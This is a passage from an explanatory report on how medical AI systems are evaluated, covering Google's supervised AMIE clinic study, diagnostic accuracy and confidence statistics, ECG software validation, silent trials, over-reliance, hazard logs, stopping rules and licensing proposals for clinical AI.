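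AMIE received no images, ECGs or medical records. Some patients had scans, blood tests or ECGs after seeing the doctor, but AMIE was no longer involved by then. AMIE ran on newer models than in the actor study, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Pro had become too slow.

The study included only patients who clinic staff had already decided didn't need emergency care. Staff would probably have sent the man with chest pain to an emergency department. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. There were 1,452 urgent care visits in the study period, and 114 patients started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 then saw the doctor. Most of the 14 who didn't finish had technical problems or departed from the study's procedures. Two others turned out to have a pregnancy-related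 or mental health concern that didn't match the reason recorded for their visit, a mismatch that a scripted actor is unlikely to introduce.

### Live supervision

A doctor watched every chat as it happened, through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven doctors took turns. They had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- They had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
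- The interaction with AMIE was causing the patient significant distress.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

When the chat ended, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working, and made no changes.

No supervisor stopped a chat, but Brodeur and colleagues report three cases in which the supervisor spoke up. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to check for a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

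The peer-reviewed version appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, and news reports of it give higher counts. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one chat, and five chats needed extra clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. A doctor also rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing a possible cancer.

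So the absence of stops doesn't mean that AMIE always did enough by itself. At least two of the supervisors' remarks concerned emergencies, where an omission could matter most. The supervisors dealt with these gaps before the patients left the call, so we can't know what would have happened otherwise.

Live supervision is a strong safeguard for a first study because a doctor can catch a dangerous statement within seconds, but it would be hard to keep up in ordinary care. Each chat occupied a doctor from start to finish, so the arrangement took more of doctors' time than it could save. The screen sharing also ruled out mobile phones and caused many of the technical problems. And a supervisor who only reads the chat may miss a symptom that AMIE never asked about.

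A cheaper arrangement is for AMIE to take the history and send its diagnosis and plan only to a doctor, who reviews them later. Google has tried this in simulation. The arrangement keeps unchecked diagnoses away from patients, but nobody would be watching if a patient described an emergency during the chat.

### Diagnoses and treatment plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's list, counting a very close match as correct.

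| Where the final diagnosis appeared | Patients | Share of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| First on AMIE's list | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 | 90% |

These are good results for a system that couldn't examine patients or read their records. But a list of seven diagnoses is much less useful than one correct answer, and it can prompt unnecessary tests. With 98 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the first diagnosis is about 46% to 66%.

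The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it often depended on the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the doctor, it would have made AMIE look more accurate. AMIE did somewhat better in those 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant and could also be explained by simpler illnesses in the 52.

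Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. A study of this size could miss a real difference, so the lack of a significant one doesn't establish that AMIE was as good as the doctors. The clinic's doctors had an advantage, since they could examine the patient, read the records and use AMIE's transcript.

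Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's reasoning traces. AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not it was right, and its confidence did not predict its accuracy. They conclude that giving doctors such traces is unlikely to improve diagnosis. That is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't test it. The team withheld the traces from the clinic's doctors, mainly because they were long. The findings more directly imply that a doctor shouldn't take AMIE's confidence as a sign that it is right.

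### What patients and doctors thought

Patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat, and still did after they had seen the doctor. Most rated AMIE as polite and a good listener, and most would use it again. But fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Patients trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier studies, presumably because the actors weren't sharing private medical information of their own. Patients answered the survey after talking to the supervisor, so their ratings may partly reflect goodwill towards the doctor.

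The clinic's doctors rated 44 chats they had read before the visit, and found 33 of them helpful for preparing. In 25 cases, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. The other 54 visits have no rating because the doctor hadn't read the transcript or didn't return the survey. In interviews, doctors compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said that patients arrived with their thoughts better organized.

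### What the results allow one to conclude

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. If it were 1%, a study of this size would have a 37% chance of recording none. For either Gemini model alone, with about 50 chats each, the upper limit is nearly 6%. If supervisors corrected or added to six of 98 chats, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 13%, so a busy clinic without supervisors could expect similar errors or omissions every week.

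These figures apply only to patients whom staff had already judged not to need emergency care. Recognising an emergency is probably the most important safety task for a system that talks to patients first, and no patient in the study needed emergency care. The patients also knew a doctor was watching, so they may have behaved more carefully than they would have alone.

Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the results can't show whether AMIE made diagnoses more accurate, visits shorter or patients healthier. The 25 changes in what doctors did could have been useful questions or needless tests. The results also can't show how many patients would have become anxious about cancer anyway from searching for their symptoms online.

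Google announced the *Lancet* paper under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). This goes further than the study's design allows, because nobody had an ordinary visit for comparison. Hits Radio quotes the paper's more cautious conclusion that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

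### Google's role and the randomised study

Google built AMIE and played a large part in both studies. The actor study's authors were all affiliated with Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the clinic study, and many of its authors were Google employees. The hospital provided the supervisors, and its ethics board approved the protocol. Hospital staff removed patients' identities from the transcripts before sending them to Google for analysis. One of the two doctors who scored AMIE's diagnoses was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

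Registering the AMIE clinic study in advance made it harder to change the main measures later. But Google has not released AMIE's code or prompts, citing the risk of unsupervised medical use, so outsiders can't rerun AMIE with a missing or swapped ECG, as they could with QoQ-Med.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a partnership with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, to run a randomised study of AMIE. Google has since said that the study has started, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The study could show whether AMIE improves care because it has a comparison group, but it will test how AMIE reads images and ECGs only if patients can send them.

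## Evidence needed before a first trial in patients

Suppose an emergency department wants to try a model that reads the ECG, chest X-ray and written record of patients with chest pain and then advises the doctor. An ethics board has to decide whether the possible benefit justifies the risk, and it needs evidence about this specific use. Only some of this evidence exists for QoQ-Med and MARCUS.

The board can't judge a model's safety from its average accuracy, so it has reason to demand more evidence. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain into a test in which a model orders examinations one at a time and decides when to name a diagnosis. On a sample of 400 visits, the best of ten open models was right about half the time. The models missed 24% to 45% of the most urgent conditions, such as heart attacks and torn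 aortas. Some of these misses would have done little harm, because the count includes wrong diagnoses that call for similar emergency care. Newer models could also beat the physicians who did the same task. But the model with the highest average score, Qwen3.8-27B, missed 30% of the urgent conditions, while a lower-scoring model missed 24.5%.

### Reporting guidelines and pass marks

Researchers have detailed guidelines for reporting their evidence. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 items to report in medical studies of language models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of diagnostic accuracy. DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues) covers the first small studies in live care.

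*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds 15 items to SPIRIT, the standard checklist for trial plans. Its companion, CONSORT-AI, by Liu and others, covers reports of finished trials.

| Guideline | Stage | What researchers have to report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Accuracy test | Where the data came from, who labelled them, external testing, fairness |
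| TRIPOD-LLM | Any language model study | Version, last training date, prompts, settings, degree of human oversight |
| DECIDE-AI | First live study | Intended use and users, safety, human factors |
| SPIRIT-AI | Trial plan | Version, handling of poor or missing inputs, how the output affects decisions |
| CONSORT-AI | Finished trial | The AI system, its inputs, its place in care, errors |

None of the five sets a pass mark. A team could follow STARD-AI perfectly while reporting that its model missed half of all heart attacks. Vasey and colleagues warn that following DECIDE-AI doesn't show that a study was well designed. A team can satisfy its item on how doctors' performance changed with practice by saying that it never measured this and giving a reason. DECIDE-AI also has no item on whether users can interpret the output, because researchers had no accepted way to measure it. A board therefore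 can't rely on the checklist to make a team test its model's reasoning traces. The board has to set its own limits, and the ones suggested below are matters of judgement.

### A fixed version and one intended use

The first page of the file should identify what the researchers tested. In DECIDE-AI, an AI system includes the supporting software and hardware as well as the algorithm. The version recorded for the chest-pain model would therefore cover the weights, encoders, prompt, image conversion, file checks and the settings that control randomness.

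Those settings matter because a language model can give different answers to the same input, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains. Researchers should run each test case several times. If 20 of 100 patients with heart attacks get the right diagnosis on some runs and a wrong one on others, the care of those 20 would depend partly on chance.

Many studies don't meet the basic requirement to name the version of the product they used. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of 36 products that read eye images, and only 35 of the studies appear to have named the version.

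The intended use also needs more precise limits than "patients with chest pain". About 20% of the visits that Wu and colleagues collected began with another complaint at triage, such as breathlessness or weakness, and chest pain appeared only in the later notes. Selecting patients by triage complaint would exclude these people, who may be harder to diagnose.

The board should reject the project at this stage if the developer can change the model without the hospital's agreement. Vasey and colleagues allow changes during an early study if researchers make them safely and report them, but the team should then repeat every test that the change could affect.

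### External validation by hospital, machine and patient

A Swedish study of a simpler product is a good example of external validation. In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) tested Queen of Hearts, software that looks for ECG signs of a completely or almost completely blocked heart artery. They used stored ECGs from 24,511 consecutive patients with chest pain at five emergency departments, of whom 467 (1.9%) had such a blockage. They classified the patients before anyone ran the software, and its maker ran it without knowing the classifications.

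| Method | Blockages found | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 51% |
| Standard ST-elevation rule | 23% | 17% |
| Rule extended to more leads and conditions | 41% | 14% |
| Conventional ECG software | 32% | 26% |

These figures are low partly because ambulance crews took patients with obvious heart attacks straight to specialist care. A model in the emergency department would have to find the remaining cases. A developer who tested on all heart attacks would get a higher score, but it wouldn't apply to the emergency department.

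The low prevalence also increases the share of alerts that are false. Of 1,000 such patients, about 20 have a blocked artery. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 18 of them and raise 98 false alarms among the other 980, so about 16% of its 116 alerts would be correct. Queen of Hearts raised about 20 alerts per 1,000 patients and half were correct, but it missed nine of the 19 blockages. Which model is better depends on what follows an alert. A hospital could tolerate 98 false alarms if each one led to a second look at the ECG, but not if each one sent a patient for an invasive procedure.

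To measure sensitivity well, researchers need enough patients who have the disease:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable error. If p is 90% and d is 5 percentage points, n is about 138. At 2% prevalence, finding 138 cases takes about 6,900 patients. The five Swedish departments together supplied about 1,230 suitable patients a month, so they could reach that number in under six months. A single department of average size would need more than two years.

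The same calculation applies to each group of patients. If a third of the cases were women, an equally precise estimate for women alone would require about 20,700 patients. Separate estimates are worthwhile because normal ECGs differ by sex and age. In leads V2 and V3, the standard threshold is a rise of 0.25 millivolts in men under 40, 0.2 in older men and 0.15 in women. A model that learned mostly from men's ECGs could miss a significant rise in a woman.

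For smaller groups, such as an ethnic minority, researchers can add stored ECGs from patients known to have had a heart attack. This is a cheap way to measure sensitivity, but they must not choose only clear-cut cases. They also need separate results for each hospital and each make of ECG and X-ray machine.

The written record can spoil a test by giving away the answer. Wu and colleagues found that the patient history in a hospital discharge summary often states the diagnosis, because doctors write it at discharge. They had a language model rewrite each history as it would have read on arrival, then checked whether it still revealed the diagnosis. Notes that doctors wrote in the first minutes after the patient arrived would be better for testing.

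A reasonable minimum is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity is above the sensitivity of the ECG software the hospital already uses. If the model misses this minimum in the whole population, the project should end. If it misses it only in one group, or a group has too few cases to tell, the team should collect more data or exclude that group from the intended use.

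### Missing, swapped and contradictory inputs

Models can describe scans they never received and can make little use of the ECGs they are given, so the evidence should include tests that deliberately change each input. Missing or unreadable ECGs are common in practice. Lindow and colleagues excluded 2,032 of 26,545 patients for this reason, about 100 patients a month across the five departments.

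| Change | Safe response | Result that should halt the project |
|---|---|---|
| ECG or X-ray missing or blank | The system reports that it is missing | The doctor receives an invented finding |
| Another patient's ECG | Software blocks it before the model runs | The doctor receives advice based on it |
| Arm electrodes swapped | The system requests a new recording | The model confidently reports a heart attack that the correct recording doesn't show |
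| Record suggests acid reflux, ECG shows a blocked artery | The model points out the conflict and treats it as urgent | The model often settles on reflux |
| Record suggests a heart attack, ECG is normal | The model reports a normal ECG and advises repeating it | The model invents a raised ST segment |

The contradictory cases are the most informative because they show which input the model follows. Researchers can make them by pairing one patient's record with the ECG of another patient of the same sex and similar age. A cardiologist should check that each pair is medically possible.

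A model that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. A model that invents no findings in 300 tests with a missing ECG could therefore still invent them in 1% of such cases, or about once a month in the Swedish departments. This is why the safeguards in the table use ordinary software to catch the wrong patient's file.

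### Calibration and the ability to decline

A doctor needs to know how much weight to give the model's advice. If the model labels patients "low risk", the team should count how many of them had a heart attack. A model that gives percentages is easier to check, but its percentages can be as badly wrong as EchoNext-Mini's.

When a disease is rare, software can be right about nearly all the patients it clears and still miss a large share of cases. Queen of Hearts cleared 24,031 patients and was right about 99% of them, but it missed 224 of the 467 blocked arteries. Software that cleared everyone would have been right about 98% of the time. The department should therefore decide in advance what rate of heart attacks it will accept among cleared patients. If the limit is 1 in 200, the team needs about 600 cleared patients with no heart attacks to be reasonably sure of meeting it.

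The model should also be able to decline when an ECG is too noisy or a patient falls outside its intended use. Developers can make a model look better by letting it decline hard cases. Suppose it answers for 80 of 100 patients with heart attacks and detects 76 of the heart attacks. Its sensitivity is 95% among the patients it answered for, but only 76% among all 100. The file should give both numbers and describe the patients it declined. If the model declines far more often for one group, such as older women, the board should ask whether the trial would be fair to them. The project should stop if the low-risk group exceeds the agreed limit.

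### The silent trial

Once the model has passed testing on stored data, the hospital can run a silent trial, in which doctors don't see the model's advice. According to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. Because the advice is hidden, the trial can't show whether it would make doctors work faster or decide differently, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out.

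Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how the team connected the model to the hospital's systems from January to June 2024. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions. The team stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and compared them each month with how long the children stayed.

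That design suits an outcome that every patient has, but a trial of the same size would be too small for a model that detects blocked heart arteries. At 2% prevalence, 1,052 patients would include about 21 cases. If the model detected 19 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 71% to 97%. EchoNext's silent trial, with nearly 85,000 patients, is closer to the scale needed for uncommon conditions.

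Checking the model's answers is the most laborious part of a silent trial, and many teams seem to do it poorly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Almost all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true for patients at the site. For chest pain, the team would have to follow patients after they go home, because a missed heart attack may be discovered days later at another hospital. Kwong and colleagues add practical requirements, including enough patients, data storage and a senior clinician to champion the project.

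A silent trial also raises an ethical problem, because the model may flag a heart attack that the doctors have missed, and by design nobody acts on the alert. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that potentially useful warnings of this kind complicate consent. One solution is for a doctor outside the treating team to review alerts within the hour. If doctors alone catch 95% of blocked arteries, the reviewer would read 116 alerts among 1,000 patients to find about one missed case. That is a lot of work, but it seems hard to justify leaving alerts about possible heart attacks unread.

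The trial should stop if sensitivity falls clearly below the range from external validation, or if the system regularly fails to fetch an ECG that exists. The team can look for a cause, such as a changed file format, but should restart the count after fixing it.

### Doctors using the model

The next study tests the doctor and the model together on stored cases, so no patient is at risk. Its main purpose is to measure over-reliance, which occurs when a doctor who would have been right accepts wrong advice from the model.

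This can cancel out the benefit of an accurate model. Suppose that, out of 100 patients with heart attacks, doctors alone catch 95 and the model catches 90. If their mistakes are independent, the model would flag 4.5 of the five patients the doctors miss, but it would also wrongly clear 9.5 patients the doctors would have caught. If doctors accept every correct alert but are wrongly reassured in half of those 9.5 cases, the model would help them catch 4.5 more heart attacks and cause them to miss 4.75. In practice, doctors and models probably miss the same subtle cases, so both numbers would be smaller.

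Losses on this scale are realistic. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues described earlier, advice from a deliberately biased model cut clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Doctors can also influence the model, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. A doctor who types "probably reflux" into the record may get the same opinion back and mistake it for independent support.

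To measure over-reliance, the researchers should ask doctors to record a diagnosis, then show them the model's advice and let them change their diagnosis. Some of the advice has to be deliberately wrong, because a good model makes too few mistakes to study. A second group of doctors should see the advice from the start, since people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway. The doctors should include juniors working at night as well as cardiologists. Trust also changes with experience, so the researchers should test the same doctors again after several weeks of mostly correct advice.

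*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a cheaper preliminary check. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 past visits, each with a list of suggested diagnoses and orders. The list came from one of two models or from what clinicians had done at the visit, and the reviewers didn't know which. Such a review can reveal bad advice before a larger study, but it doesn't show whether doctors would follow the advice.

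If doctors miss more heart attacks with the model than without it, the project should go no further, however accurate the model is alone. A redesign, such as hiding the model's advice until the doctor has read the ECG, might help, but the team would then have to repeat the study. If doctors do as well or better with the model, the hospital can move to live use. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a practical design in which a department uses the software on alternate days and compares the days with and without it.

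### Hazard analysis

The hazard log uses the earlier results to estimate how often each failure could reach a patient. One hazard is that the model reports a normal ECG when no ECG arrived. In Sweden, about 7,700 of every 100,000 patients had no usable ECG. If the model reported a normal ECG for half of these patients, and 2% of them had a blocked artery, about 77 patients with a blocked artery would be falsely reassured. A file check that stopped 99% of the faulty requests would reduce this to fewer than one.

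This estimate assumes that the check fails at random. A software update could disable it for everyone at once, so the log should also include failures that affect many patients together, and the team should test what happens when the check is off.

A torn aorta needs its own entry because it is too rare to affect the average scores much, yet mistaking it for a heart attack can be dangerous, since drugs given to prevent clotting can make the bleeding worse. The team would need to gather known cases from many hospitals, because one department might take decades to see 138 cases.

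The board should refuse the trial if the doctor's attention is the only safeguard against any potentially fatal hazard, since the previous study may already have shown that this attention is unreliable.

### Stopping rules, consent and monitoring

The first live trial will still be too small to rule out rare harm. If 100 patients use the system without harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of harm. This limit is too low for the risk of missing a blocked artery, because only about two of the 100 patients would have one. The trial would need about 5,000 participants to include 100 with a blocked artery.

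Stopping rules based on counts have the same weakness. Suppose a trial has 500 patients, ten of them with a blocked artery, and stops if doctors miss two of those ten. If the normal miss rate is 5%, the rule would stop a harmless trial about 9% of the time. If the model raised the miss rate to 20%, the rule would stop the trial only 62% of the time. The trial should therefore also pause after any death or serious delay in which the advice may have played a part, and whenever a doctor receives advice based on another patient's data or on an invented finding.

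The SPIRIT checklist already covers when to withdraw a treatment from a participant and who sits on the data monitoring committee. The committee should be independent of the developer and able to halt the trial by itself. Between its meetings, someone should check daily how many inputs failed, how often the model declined to answer and how often doctors overruled it. A sudden change in any of these could reveal a fault before it harms someone. For the first patients, a second doctor could supervise each case live, as in AMIE's clinic study.

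Consent is difficult because patients with chest pain are frightened and have little time. Investigators should explain briefly that a computer will advise the doctor, that it can be wrong and that refusing won't delay care. Patients too ill to understand this should not be in a first trial. Vasey and colleagues also regard the doctors as participants, since researchers collect data about their decisions, so the doctors may need to consent too. In the United States, investigators would also have to determine whether the trial needs the FDA's permission under the investigational device rules.

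### How much evidence is enough

Some researchers want evidence like this for every use in every hospital. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden argues that a tool can work in one hospital and fail in another. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) also argues against relying on existing studies, because they tend to exclude ambiguous patients and rare catastrophic cases. One such study reported that an autonomous system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 primary care visits, but this is weak evidence of how the system would perform on the patients left out.

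A general model may have too many uses for a separate file on each. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) propose licensing such models much as states license doctors. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out the details. A model would pass an examination for each skill and then work under supervision in an accredited hospital, like a junior doctor in a residency. Its licence would specify which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. The model would repeat its tests every year, and a board could suspend it. Supervising doctors and hospitals would be liable for high-risk tasks, and developers would become liable as the model worked more independently.

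Licensing doctors works partly because people who have one clinical skill tend to have related ones. A doctor who can explain an ECG can usually find the abnormal wave on it, whereas ECG-R1 often names the right diagnosis but can't point to the evidence for it. Passing an examination is therefore weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a person's. The licensing proposal is still close to the evidence file, because it limits each licence to stated functions and lets hospitals check the model locally. The supervised period could include a silent trial and a study of over-reliance. The proposal's main advantage is that a licensing board would keep checking the model afterwards as it changes.

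Others emphasise the harm of waiting. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter support licensing and link the right policies to easing staff shortages. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, puts more weight on speed. It guarantees a licensing decision within 90 days and requires a two-thirds board vote for any rule restricting what AI may do. The deadline need not weaken safety if applicants must submit a complete file. The voting rule is more worrying, because a majority of the board could see a danger and still be unable to pass a restriction.

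Delay can harm patients. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence*, which used the same Swedish patients, reports that only 5.4% of those with a blocked artery had their heart arteries examined within the recommended 90 minutes. Queen of Hearts flagged about 136 more patients with a blocked artery than the standard rule did, or roughly seven a month. A six-month silent trial would postpone a possible earlier warning for about 40 people. Some of them would not benefit from the warning, because their doctors would have recognised the heart attack anyway.

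That estimate applies to a single-purpose product with good external results. For a general model that misses a quarter or more of urgent diagnoses, the same six months might prevent harm, and without the file nobody can tell which kind of model they have. The case for a shorter file is strongest where patients would otherwise see no specialist. A rural clinic could reasonably compare the model with the care its patients get now and accept a lower pass mark than a city hospital with cardiologists on call. But the clinic would have fewer people able to notice wrong advice, so it has the least justification for skipping the tests of missing inputs and over-reliance. Those tests use stored cases, and several clinics could share the work.
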